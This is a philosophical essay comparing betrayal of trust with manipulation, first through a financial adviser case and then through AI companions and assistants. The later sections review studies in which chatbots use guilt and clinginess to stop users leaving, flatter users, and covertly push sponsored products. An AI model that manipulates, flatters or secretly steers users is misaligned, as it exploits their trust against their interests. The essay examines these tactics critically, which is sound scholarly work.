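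He begins with what people mean by betraying trust. Only the trusted person can do it, only the person who trusted them is wronged by it, and the trusted person must know they are trusted. They betray that trust by failing to do the very thing they were trusted to do, even if they protect the other person's interests in some other way. Wronging someone in a respect in which she never trusted them is not a betrayal of her trust.

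Suppose Andy goes to a conference, relying on Sara to feed his laboratory mice. If they die, he will lose at least two years' work on his dissertation. If Sara has done nothing to encourage him, she may have to help, but so may anyone else who knows about the mice, and a timely warning may be enough. It makes no difference if Andy also expects her to act out of affection for him. If she invites him to rely on her but reserves the right to change her mind, she has a special duty to protect him from loss, which she can still meet by warning him in time. If she promises to feed the mice, she has to do so even if Andy does not trust her at all.

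O'Neil concludes that trust cannot create a duty to do as trusted where none existed, but it can create a second duty to respect an existing one. If Sara has made a promise and knows that Andy trusts her to keep it, then breaking it also betrays his trust. This conclusion affects the reductive view too. If O'Neil is correct, the client's right to her adviser's judgement cannot come from her trust alone, so it has to come from something the adviser did, such as telling her to leave it to him.

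The second duty arises because trust can be an honour. To trust someone in this sense is to believe that he would reliably respect an obligation, even if he were tempted not to. Parents who think that the babysitter would neglect their child if her friends came round don't trust her in this way, however unlikely her friends are to come. Valuing an honour properly involves living up to it. If a person knows that someone thinks well of him, he insults her by not living up to her opinion.

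O'Neil also considers whether "therapeutic" trust, such as parents may place in an irresponsible teenager, could be betrayed because it is a gift. But wronging a benefactor in any way is ungrateful, so if trust were a gift, the teenager would betray it even by wronging his parents in a matter they had never trusted him with. An honour requires him only to live up to the particular good opinion it expresses.

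This explains why a breach of trust can be insulting, but the insult seems a small part of what the adviser did. If he apologised for not living up to the client's high opinion of him, she could fairly reply that she minded his working against her much more.

O'Neil's account also does not sharply separate the adviser from the stranger. He thinks a stranger at an airport can betray the trust of a traveller who leaves her luggage with him. The stranger who misled the client therefore betrayed her trust too, if he knew that she trusted him not to mislead her. O'Neil allows that in brief encounters people often cannot tell whether others trust them or merely see no need for precautions. The stranger may therefore not have known that the client trusted him, whereas the adviser, after ten years, certainly did.

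### Failing trust and abusing it

An adviser who forgets to review a client's savings for three years fails her trust, but he does not use it to get anything. Another adviser looks after his client's savings perfectly, then uses her confidence in him to get her to lend his son $5,000. She never asked for his advice about the loan, so he has arguably done everything she trusted him to do. But he has still abused her trust by using it to get what he wanted.

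O'Neil treats abuse of trust as a wrong related to betrayal but separate from it. In earlier work he argued that lying abuses trust, and he explained abuse and betrayal as violations of different demands of gratitude for being trusted. The adviser in the example betrays the client's trust by failing to use his judgement for her benefit, and abuses it by counting on it to stop her from checking the charges.

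The abuse of trust best supports the gravity view. Every manipulator uses some feature of his target against her, and one who abuses trust uses something she gave him for her own protection. That looks like a worse instance of the same wrong. Failing someone's trust fits the two-wrongs view better, because people can do it without manipulating anyone.

### Loyalty and close relationships

Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Stout (2022), in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, complains that most later philosophers have ignored this distinction. He argues that every betrayal breaches trust but that many breaches of trust are not betrayals. A climber whose partner drops the rope has not been betrayed. A getaway driver who fails to bring a fast car to a bank robbery lets the gang down, but she betrays it if she tells the police about the plan. A passer-by who promises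 the gang to keep quiet and then goes to the police breaches its trust but does not betray the gang, because he was never a member.

According to Stout, betrayal is possible only in a relationship partly made up of a commitment to loyalty, which means taking someone's side against possible rivals. Advice doesn't obviously involve such a commitment. Stout lists trust in experts as a kind of trust without the risk of betrayal, and an adviser who misread the table of charges would only have let his client down. But the adviser in the example served the company that paid his commission. He is more like an author who promises a paper to one journal and sends it to a competitor, which Stout thinks may count as a betrayal. The fiduciary duty of loyalty forbids much the same thing.

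Avishai Margalit, in *On Betrayal* (2017), ties betrayal to closer relationships still. He thinks it undermines "thick" relations, such as those between relatives and friends, and gives the victim a reason to reconsider what the relationship meant. This fits the case of a wife who discovers that her husband has been gaslighting her, since she may have to reinterpret years of her marriage. On Margalit's view, the adviser would betray his client only if ten years of dealings had made him something like a friend. That seems too restrictive, because a client who never much liked her adviser can still say that he betrayed her.

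### If the client loses nothing

When the client loses $89,000 either way, the harm view gives no reason to think the adviser worse, but the other three views do. Suppose instead that the more expensive fund happens to return 6.5% a year before charges, while her old fund still returns 5%. After 20 years she has about $562,000, rather than the $511,000 she would have had in the old fund. Neither man foresaw this, and each gave his advice to earn the commission.

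A defender of the harm view can say that both men exposed her to a likely loss, but the risk was the same, so it does not make the adviser's conduct worse.

Hinchman offers a reason to think the adviser betrayed her anyway. In his terms, someone disappoints another person's trust by not doing what she trusted him to do. The adviser recommended a fund that turned out well, so in that respect he did not disappoint her. But Hinchman argues that trust can be betrayed without being disappointed. His example is a self-absorbed adviser who shows no concern for the needs of the person she is advising, and gives him the right advice only because his needs happen to resemble her own.

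O'Neil's account of obligation leads to a similar result. He thinks an obligation rules out giving weight to certain considerations. If Sara has promised Andy that she will feed the mice, she can wrong him just by giving weight to the inconvenience when she decides whether to feed them, even if she then does. Likewise, the adviser wronged his client when he let the commission influence his recommendation, before anyone knew how the fund would perform.

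These arguments favour the two-wrongs view, but Hinchman denies that betrayal is always a moral failing, since someone may betray trust by honestly misunderstanding what an agreement requires. The adviser cannot use this excuse, because he knew he was serving himself.

Fiduciary law recognises breaches that cause no loss, but this probably does not settle whether morality should too, because the law's no-profit rule is meant to deter. Courts applied it even to the solicitor in *Boardman v Phipps*, and few people would say that he had seriously betrayed anyone.

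Deterrence alone does not explain why the profit should go to the beneficiary rather than the state, although the prospect of receiving it gives her a reason to sue. But the rule also protects clients who never trusted their advisers, which is why O'Neil thinks it misleading to call a fiduciary's betrayal a betrayal of trust. The rule therefore supports, at most, the idea that disloyalty is a wrong of its own, and not the idea that failing to live up to someone's trust is a further wrong.

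### If she never finds out

If the client dies without finding out, she never feels angry, blames herself or becomes wary of other advisers. A defender of the harm view can say that people still blame the adviser more because they are used to cases in which victims find out.

She could also say that an undiscovered betrayal is itself a harm. Thomas Nagel argued that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, not that betrayal is bad because discovering it makes people unhappy. But she would then concede most of what the two-wrongs view claims, because she would be counting betrayal as bad apart from its effects.

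The other views can easily explain this case. An adviser who carefully hides what he did may badly want to keep his client's good opinion. But as O'Neil says of people who conceal a breach of trust, wanting to keep someone's good opinion is different from living up to it.

Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, discusses the opposite case, in which someone feels betrayed although nobody has broken a commitment to him. After a ship sank, rescuers took the officers from the lifeboats first and left the men on a raft in the water for another six or seven hours. One surviving sailor knew that this was normal procedure but was horrified to find that his own side considered him expendable. Kirton accepts that the sailor really felt betrayed but distinguishes this feeling from betrayal as a blameworthy act. So we cannot tell whether someone was betrayed just from whether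 he feels betrayed.

### If he manipulates her for her own good

The adviser in the earlier example frightens his client out of giving her savings to a fraudster and earns nothing by it. She would not listen to an honest warning, so he tells her exaggerated stories about destitute widows. In the other version, a stranger who overhears her in a café does the same.

If harm is all that matters, neither man has done anything wrong. Many people would think both should have found a more honest way, if there was one. But the adviser does not seem worse than the stranger, and he may be easier to excuse, since protecting her savings is his job.

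This is a problem for the gravity view. If trust simply made manipulation graver, the adviser's manipulation would be worse here too. A defender could reply that trust makes manipulation graver only when the manipulator acts against the purpose his victim trusted him for. That is plausible, but it means that manipulation is graver when it is also a betrayal, and the gravity view then differs little from the two-wrongs view.

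On Stout's account, the adviser has not betrayed her, because he did not side with anyone against her. Hinchman, who holds that people can be true to a promise without doing exactly what they promised, gives a cleaner case. A farmer named Ben promises to harvest the crops of two friends, Albert and Andrew, while they are away. Locusts attack Ben's farm and Albert's next door, and Ben spends his time fighting them off instead of harvesting. Harvesting Albert's crops during the attack would have damaged them more than leaving them. Ben owes Andrew an apology, but he owes Albert only an explanation, because fighting the locusts served the purpose of his promise to Albert.

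The adviser's case differs somewhat from Ben's. When the client learns why he told her those stories, she may thank him for saving her money and still want an apology for the way he did it. The two-wrongs view explains this well, since on that view he manipulated her but did not betray her. A reductive theorist would have to say either that he infringed a right to candour or that she has no complaint.

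### If she no longer trusts him

The client in the earlier example thinks her adviser is a crook but has left her savings with him. Suppose he frightens her into the more expensive fund. On O'Neil's account, he did not betray her trust, because she did not think well of him and so gave him no honour to live up to. He still committed what O'Neil calls a fiduciary betrayal, which depends on his role and not on her attitude.

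Stout would say that the client was trusting her adviser after all, because he distinguishes the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour. A climber with nothing else to hold may grab the hand of a partner he does not trust, and in doing so he trusts the partner not to let go. Judas could betray Jesus, even if Jesus knew that he would, because Jesus kept him as an apostle and so relied on his loyalty. In the same way, the client relies on her adviser by leaving her savings in his care. Kirton gives a more everyday example, in which a person who correctly suspects a partner of cheating is no less betrayed for having suspected it.

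O'Neil and Stout disagree here mainly about what to call a breach of trust. Both allow that the adviser betrayed her in some sense. He probably wronged her a little less than he would have wronged a client who believed in him, since he did not abuse her trust or insult her good opinion. But he still seems worse than the stranger. If so, the difference between the two men comes mostly from what the adviser undertook to do, rather than from how she felt about him.

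The two-wrongs view can accommodate this if the second wrong is disloyalty, but not if it is only a failure to live up to trust. The reductive view accommodates it easily, because a client who becomes suspicious still has a right to loyal advice.

### Counting the same fact twice

The adviser both manipulated and betrayed the client by hiding his commission and playing on her fear. A critic may therefore say that the two-wrongs view counts one wrong twice. O'Neil's account is open to this objection because he holds that anyone who betrays trust also violates some other obligation.

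But one act can wrong someone in two ways, and we have a good reason to count the wrongs separately if each can occur without the other. The stranger manipulates the client but isn't disloyal to her, and an adviser who sells her financial records to her business rival is disloyal without manipulating her.

The objection is stronger when the influence is manipulative only because of the relationship. For example, selective advice that would be innocent from an acquaintance is manipulative when it comes from a paid adviser. The adviser's disloyalty already explains why the advice is manipulative, so counting it again as a second wrong would be a mistake. The reductive view gives a simpler account of such cases.

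### Strangers who prey on the helpless

A man selling roof repairs door to door frightens a widower with dementia by telling him that his roof might fall in, then sells him a repair he does not need. A month later, the widower has forgotten, so the salesman comes back and does it again. The widower does not trust the salesman or even recognise him, yet his conduct seems at least as bad as the adviser's.

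The case shows that the worst manipulation doesn't always come from a trusted person, but manipulation by a trusted person could still be worse, other things being equal. To test that, we have to imagine that the widower's own adviser sold him the repairs. Many people would think this worse, though perhaps not by much.

The gravity view has an attractive explanation of both cases. If manipulation is a graver wrong the less its target can resist it, then dementia and trust can both make it graver. But this does not explain why the adviser who frightens his client away from a fraudster acts no worse than the stranger in the café, since the client's trust also makes her less able to resist the adviser.

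### Trust that deserved no loyalty

Stout's definition implies that a getaway driver who reports her gang to the police betrays it. She may still have done the right thing, and it is hard to believe that she wronged the robbers even slightly. Stout can accept this, because he does not claim that loyalty is always good. But anyone who uses his definition to show that betrayal is a pro tanto wrong has to explain which loyalties people owe.

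O'Neil's account already contains a restriction of this kind. He says that expecting someone to keep a seriously immoral promise does not honour him. A gang that trusts its driver to keep quiet about a robbery therefore gives her nothing to live up to.

Advisers can face a similar problem. Suppose a client asks her adviser to help her hide money that a court has ordered her to pay to her former husband. The adviser agrees, then changes his mind and tricks her into disclosing the account. He had no duty to keep the secret, so he did not wrong her by being disloyal. She might still object to the trick, since he could have told her openly that he would not help.

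## How AI advisers and companions win trust and use it

The client stopped checking her adviser's work because he had told her to leave her savings to him. A company can encourage similar reliance on an AI adviser or companion without saying so outright, through its advertising, the product's design and the style of the system's replies. Many people do come to rely on these systems, and researchers have begun to test what happens when a system then works against its users.

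### Slogans, memory and confidences

An AI companion is a system offered or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp 2025) lists the slogans of six popular companion apps. Replika's is "The AI companion who cares". Flourish, a mental wellness app, has "24/7 Wellness Buddy". Character.ai has "Millions of user-created Characters and voices", which promises entertainment more than care. A reasonable person, the standard in Perry's test, would take Replika's slogan as inviting more than reliance on a working product, because it claims the goodwill that Baier thought essential to trust.

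Replika and Flourish give each user a single companion, and an app may also keep a record of her profile and past conversations. The record makes the companion more useful, because she doesn't have to explain again who her sister is. It also makes leaving harder, because a rival app would have no information about her, just as a new adviser would lack what her adviser of ten years knows.

General-purpose systems can invite trust too. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that a humanlike manner may lead users to think that a system understands them, is paying attention and is competent to advise. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a woman who used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, for routine tasks. When she asked it for an essay, it added an acknowledgement thanking its "human romantic partner".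 She took this as a confession of love, and they began what she regards as a romantic relationship.

Between people, intimacy usually grows when one person reveals something risky and the other accepts it. Hiniker and colleagues found chatbots imitating both steps. The chatbots treated ordinary remarks as brave confessions and thanked users for their trust. They also produced confessions of their own, and assured users that they would never judge them or tell anyone. But a chatbot cannot make that promise on behalf of the company that runs it, which may use the conversation to target advertisements.

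### How many people use them

De Freitas and colleagues say that hundreds of millions of people worldwide use companion apps. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

Many people also use AI for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of with people, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes a Pew Research Center finding that only 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support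 or guidance. The surveys asked teenagers different questions, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

Between 30 and 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025, according to figures collected in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026).

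All of these surveys measure use, and people can use a chatbot without trusting it. Someone may ask one about a quarrel with her sister without taking the answer seriously, as she might read a horoscope.

### The fake friend dilemma

Most companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they generally earn more when people stay longer. General-purpose chatbots are expensive to run, so the companies that run them have a similar incentive. Salvi and colleagues note that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, although the industry had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

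*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a situation in which users trust an AI system that appears supportive while it pursues goals that conflict with their own. Erickson lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance among the possible harms. A companion or adviser becomes more helpful as the user tells it more, but whoever controls it also gains more information to use against her.

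The company behind a fake friend in this sense may sincerely build a supportive product and only later start selling access to its users. It is then more like the adviser who served his client honestly for ten years before he took a commission than like Madoff, who set out to deceive his investors. Neither the user nor the client has much reason to notice the change. In one of Erickson's examples, a person asks for advice on small-business loans on a platform that has taken money from payday lenders. Unless someone tells her about the money, the answer may look like any other.

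### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues looked for manipulation when a user tries to leave a conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. People did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with Flourish and with a companion from an earlier experiment. They said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations.

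They then tested Replika, Chai, Character.ai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Flourish in 200 conversations each. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers classified each reply. Only the apps' replies were real, though the paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", and actual users might have chatted differently.

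The researchers found six manipulative tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34% of manipulative replies)
- implying that the chatbot will suffer if she goes (21%)
- pressing her to answer a question (20%)
- hinting at something she will miss (16%)
- describing physical restraint, or acting as if she needs permission to leave (13%)
- carrying on as if she had not said goodbye (3%)

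The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish used none, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without these tactics.

These figures describe replies to goodbyes, and most conversations don't include a goodbye. If people said goodbye to these apps as often as in the three sets of earlier conversations, about 4 to 9% of all conversations would include a manipulative reply of this kind. The share would be much higher among heavy users, who say goodbye more often.

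The source of the tactics is also unclear. The researchers chatted with popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and Character.ai advertises its characters as user-created. A character that a user wrote as a jealous lover may try to stop people leaving because that is its role, not because anyone at the company wanted longer sessions. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from developers' instructions or from model training, and whether designers know how common they are.

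### Whether the tactics work

In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, then said goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

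| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| The chatbot will suffer | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

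All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did. The researchers report that manipulative goodbyes raised engagement by up to 14 times, which appears to refer to the rise from just 0.23 messages to 3.60. But even the most effective tactic kept people chatting for less than a minute and a half longer.

When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, people stayed out of curiosity. Other tactics made some people angry enough to write back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed, though 15 minutes is probably too short for anyone to feel guilty about leaving a chatbot. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

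People most resented the tactics of restraint and neediness. Some participants later complained on Reddit that the chatbot had been "clingy" or "possessive", and one was reminded of a former girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if they broke up. Mark kept Carola at the lunch table in roughly the same way. People who read about these two tactics were also more likely to say the company deserved to be sued.

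Hinting that the user would miss something kept people longest, yet caused no measurable increase in any of these complaints. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply but apparently did not mind much. That makes the tactic attractive to a company, which could keep users longer with little damage to its reputation. However, in a 2026 talk, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas added that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive a manipulative intent. This is close to an experimental version of Baier's expressibility test. The tactic fails that test, even if the user would not be angry, because it relies on a curiosity that weakens once she sees what the message is for.

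### Design that exploits attachment

Hiniker and colleagues use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, getting people to serve the product's interests instead of their own. An older example is a button that makes customers say they like paying full price in order to decline an offer. Chatbots allow much more elaborate versions, and Hiniker and colleagues describe seven: starting arguments, isolating users from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endlessly prolonging conversations, asking for care, praising excessively and gaslighting.

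Some of their examples resemble manipulation between partners. Users reported companions that accused them of not really loving them. Arguing used up the free messages, so the user then had to pay to keep defending himself. Another user described a companion that would interrupt a cheerful chat to beg not to be forgotten. She could delete such a message and generate another, but felt bad when she did. One chatbot helped a user cut off contact with someone she knew, and others suggested ways to get away from parents. Frida similarly gained power over Ruth partly by controlling her son's telephone calls.

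Other examples from Hiniker and colleagues are less convincing. General-purpose chatbots often end an answer by offering to do something else, such as suggesting more ways to cook potatoes. This may waste time, but a helpful shop assistant makes similar offers. Hiniker and colleagues also apply the word "gaslighting" to some replies that contradict a user's low opinion of herself, but disputing one harsh remark is not obviously gaslighting in Abramson's sense.

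The examples come from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations on Character.ai. The people in romantic relationships chose which parts of their logs to share, and the researcher was looking for problems. So the examples show that chatbots produce such messages, but not how often. They also don't show that a company designed the messages to raise revenue, although Hiniker and colleagues explain how each pattern could do so.

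### Agreement that earns trust

A chatbot can also win trust by giving worse advice. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed what users had done, or proposed to do, 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Companies have since released newer models, so the rates may differ today.

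Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or challenged them. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to consult it again. Across the experiments that compared trust in the two chatbots, sycophancy raised trust in the chatbot's ability by 6 to 8% and in its integrity by 6 to 9%.

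The "dependence" in the paper's title refers only to this intention to return, stated after a single conversation. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Even so, it is worrying that trust rose when the advice was flawed. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. In one experiment, sycophantic responses affected people more if they thought the source was objective.

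This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies train models partly on what users like, and users like agreement. Klenk's definition of manipulation as negligent influence fits well here, since the training favours replies that please people, whether or not those replies help them see their reasons. A company that knows this and keeps training this way because agreement brings users back is harder to excuse, since it would be counting on users to mistake flattery for an independent opinion.

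### Chatbots with something to sell

Other experiments gave chatbots a hidden aim. Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, after randomly picking a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models either only displayed the sponsored books first or also followed instructions to persuade people to choose them.

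On the search page, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, not reliably more than the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot only displayed the sponsored books first, 26.8% chose one. When it also tried to persuade participants, 61.2% did, and only 22% of those it tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Cain's experiments on human advisers also found that disclosure protected people poorly. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intention, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but fewer than 15% of them reported any bias. So a company may have to choose between more sales and a lower chance of detection.

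The experiment shows that chatbots can steer people, but not that the steering harmed them. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the rest. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as anyone else. By contrast, the client's new fund was certain to cost more than her old one.

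People showed slight signs of feeling let down. After the researchers explained which books were sponsored, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about 5 percentage points where the chatbot had tried to persuade them. It fell by 3.2 points where the chatbot had only displayed sponsored books first, and by 1.2 points on the search page, where the drop could be due to chance. People may expect a chatbot to be on their side in a way they don't expect of a search page, though a two-point gap is slim evidence for this.

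*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and Liu, 2025) comes closer to the client's case, because its manipulative chatbots pushed people towards harmful options. In the experiment, 233 people made financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. In the financial decisions, about 60% of those who talked to a manipulative chatbot moved towards a harmful option, compared with 35.8% in the comparison group. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% and 12.8%. The sample is small for so many comparisons, but the differences are large.

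People can sometimes defend themselves easily against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) to the user's message removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve language models tested. But the paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that such a request does not solve. A client who asked a chatbot for a table of both funds and their charges would probably have seen the difference between 0.2% and 1.2%, but someone who trusts her adviser has less reason to ask. The tests also had no human participants, so they don't show what people would go on to buy.

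### Trust, novelty or habit

These studies give good evidence that manipulative chatbots can change what people do in the short run, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots do so by exploiting trust. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1,160 people, hinting that users would miss something worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. If the tactic depended on trust built up during the chat, it should have worked better after the longer conversation. It may instead have worked through curiosity, which people can feel even about what a stranger was going to say.

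One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments also suggests that people can take advice without much trust in its source, as the passengers who followed the lottery adviser did. Some of the 801 participants believed that another person had written the advice, and the others knew that it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from a person trusted the source considerably more, particularly its integrity, but sycophantic advice affected both groups' judgements about equally.

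The shopping experiment is also inconclusive. Nobody tried to persuade people on the search page, so the same sales talk might have worked there too. Novelty may also have helped the chatbots, since someone shopping with one for the first time has not yet learned what to ignore. Companion apps have the opposite problem, because a user who returns every night may do so mostly out of habit, as people return to a game they no longer much enjoy.

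A better test would copy the comparison between the adviser and the stranger. Researchers could recruit people who had used the same assistant for a year, then give half their usual assistant and half an unfamiliar one. Both assistants would have the same hidden instruction and use the same words. If more people chose the expensive fund with the familiar assistant, trust would be a plausible reason, but researchers would still need to rule out habit. The romance-scam experiment suggests that such trust may develop within a week.

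None of these experiments followed people for long enough to show lasting harm. De Freitas and colleagues say researchers still need to study long-term repeated exposure, effects on adolescents, and psychological harm to people who rely on companions for emotional support. There is evidence of strong attachment, though. Replika's users reported something like grief when the company removed its erotic role-play feature.

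### What companions do for people

Companions also help some users. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In part of that work, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Neither a week of conversations nor a single manipulative goodbye is enough to show lasting benefit or harm.

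The finding makes it harder to object to every feature that invites trust. A companion that remembers a user's bad week and asks about it may make her feel heard, and so less lonely. It may also make her more reluctant to log off when it begs her to stay. Removing the memory and the warm tone would make her safer from manipulation but could remove much of the benefit. The case against manipulative responses to goodbyes is much simpler, because people did not stay because they were enjoying themselves, and Flourish offered companionship without such responses.

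## Whether AI systems or their providers owe these duties

If a companion app keeps a user talking for another minute by begging her to stay, it is not obvious who has wronged her. The app may be incapable of wronging anyone, and its developers have never spoken to her.

### Whether an AI can betray

Some philosophers think the idea of trusting AI is confused. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports Freiman's view that speaking of trusting artefacts is a category mistake, because people can genuinely trust only other persons.

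Hatherley (2020) similarly argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that patients can rely on an accurate AI system but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill towards them and cannot bear an obligation. He compares trusting it to trusting the sun to rise. If it missed a fatal illness, people would blame its designers, the hospital or the supervising doctor.

The comparison suits a diagnostic system better than a chatbot, because a chatbot adapts its replies to what a user tells it. But adapting does not show goodwill, since a good sales script adapts too. If Hatherley is right, an AI companion can disappoint its user but not betray her.

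Even if AI systems cannot owe these duties, someone else might. Hatherley sets aside trust in institutions, such as a patient's trust in a hospital, and the people he says we would blame could plausibly owe the patient something. Baier includes "artificial" persons, such as firms and nations, among those we can trust. *Network of AI and trustworthy*, a 2023 paper, holds that an AI is trustworthy only if the technology is reliable and the other agents involved are trustworthy. Similarly, a patient who trusts a hospital scanner may be trusting the people who maintain it.

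A firm's goodwill is hard to define, though perhaps a firm has it if its policies give weight to customers' interests for their own sake. Hawley's account avoids the problem because it requires only a commitment, which companies often make. A chatbot probably makes no commitment when it assures a user that it will never tell anyone her secrets, but a company that designs it to give such assurances can hardly deny that they are the company's own commitments.

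### Lange's fiduciary argument

In an August 2026 paper, Lange argues that companies can be fiduciaries to the people who use their AI assistants. He calls these companies "developers", but he means whichever company exercises the relevant control.

The argument that providers owe these duties begins with their discretion over what the system remembers, what personality it has and when it intervenes if a user seems to be in trouble. These decisions affect the user's mental health, her time and her capacity to make up her own mind. She is vulnerable to them because she cannot inspect the training data or the provider's tests, so she cannot tell whether the provider shaped a reply for her benefit or its own. She can share less or leave, but neither protects her from a decision she never hears about. Her reliance grows as she returns, because she has told the system more, adjusted it to suit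 her and perhaps become attached to it.

Lange also requires an undertaking, which he thinks the company makes through design. A system built for advice, companionship or support seems attentive, constant and concerned. It therefore gives the impression of acting for the user and encourages her to rely on the company's continuing judgement. Lange measures the strength of the undertaking by the system's purpose, how much it invites her to disclose, and how long the company intends her to keep using it. Once the undertaking is strong enough, the company owes her loyalty, care, good faith and candour, although these duties are more demanding for a companion app than for a productivity tool.

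The most doubtful step is the claim that the company undertook to act for the user. Like the wine waiter in the car-loan case, a chatbot can be friendly and attentive while its maker keeps its interest in selling subscriptions. Intimate disclosures and long use are good evidence that a user relies on the company, but weaker evidence that the company agreed to act for her. Lange's argument works best when the company has also in effect promised loyalty, as Replika arguably does by advertising a companion "who cares".

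Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* draws on a review of the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of 19 April 2026. In those terms, the companies did not expressly accept duties of loyalty, and they put the risk of relying on the system's advice on the user. Express denials of fiduciary status appeared instead in terms for businesses. Lange thinks such terms cannot cancel an undertaking that the company makes continuously through the product.

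### What the four duties would require

A candid companion would not tell a user that it will always be there if the company may close the service next year. Lange thinks that the system must be candid in the conversation itself, not only in a warning at sign-up that it tends to flatter people, because the user will probably forget the warning or assume that the reply in front of her is an exception.

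The duty of care includes a duty to look for harm. A user who reads one exchange at a time may not notice that her beliefs have become steadily stranger over several months, but the company could detect such patterns across many users. Lange says the company breaches the duty of care if it could find out and does not, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

Good faith concerns a company's reasons for changing its system. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it thinks this is good for them. The company expects to lose engagement, announces the change in advance and gives its real reasons, so it is neither selfish nor secretive. But some users had set up the assistant to work differently, and the company has replaced their choice with its own view of how they should use it. Lange counts this as a breach of good faith even if the company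 is right about what is good for them.

Loyalty requires the company to eliminate conflicts of interest if it can, for instance by refusing commissions on the products its assistant recommends. If it cannot eliminate a conflict, it must prevent the conflict from affecting its judgement. Lange suggests separating the staff responsible for retaining users from those who design the replies, having outsiders review the training, and recording the reasons for each decision. If that is also impossible, the company must stop the activity.

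Whether a company has a conflict of interest depends on what it trains its system to achieve. It has none if it trains the system on feedback that tracks whether the system helped people. Satisfaction ratings measure this imperfectly, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. Relying on them becomes disloyal if the company knows that the ratings reward flattery and does nothing because honest replies would reduce engagement. Training on retention or revenue creates a conflict from the start.

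Lange thinks such conflicts are harder to neutralise in AI than in finance. An adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas training can shape an AI system's replies to retain users. The contrast may be less sharp than that, because human advisers often persuade themselves that the product that earns them a commission is the better one. Nobody can retrain them as a provider can retrain a model.

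### Why an engagement motive can be a breach without harm

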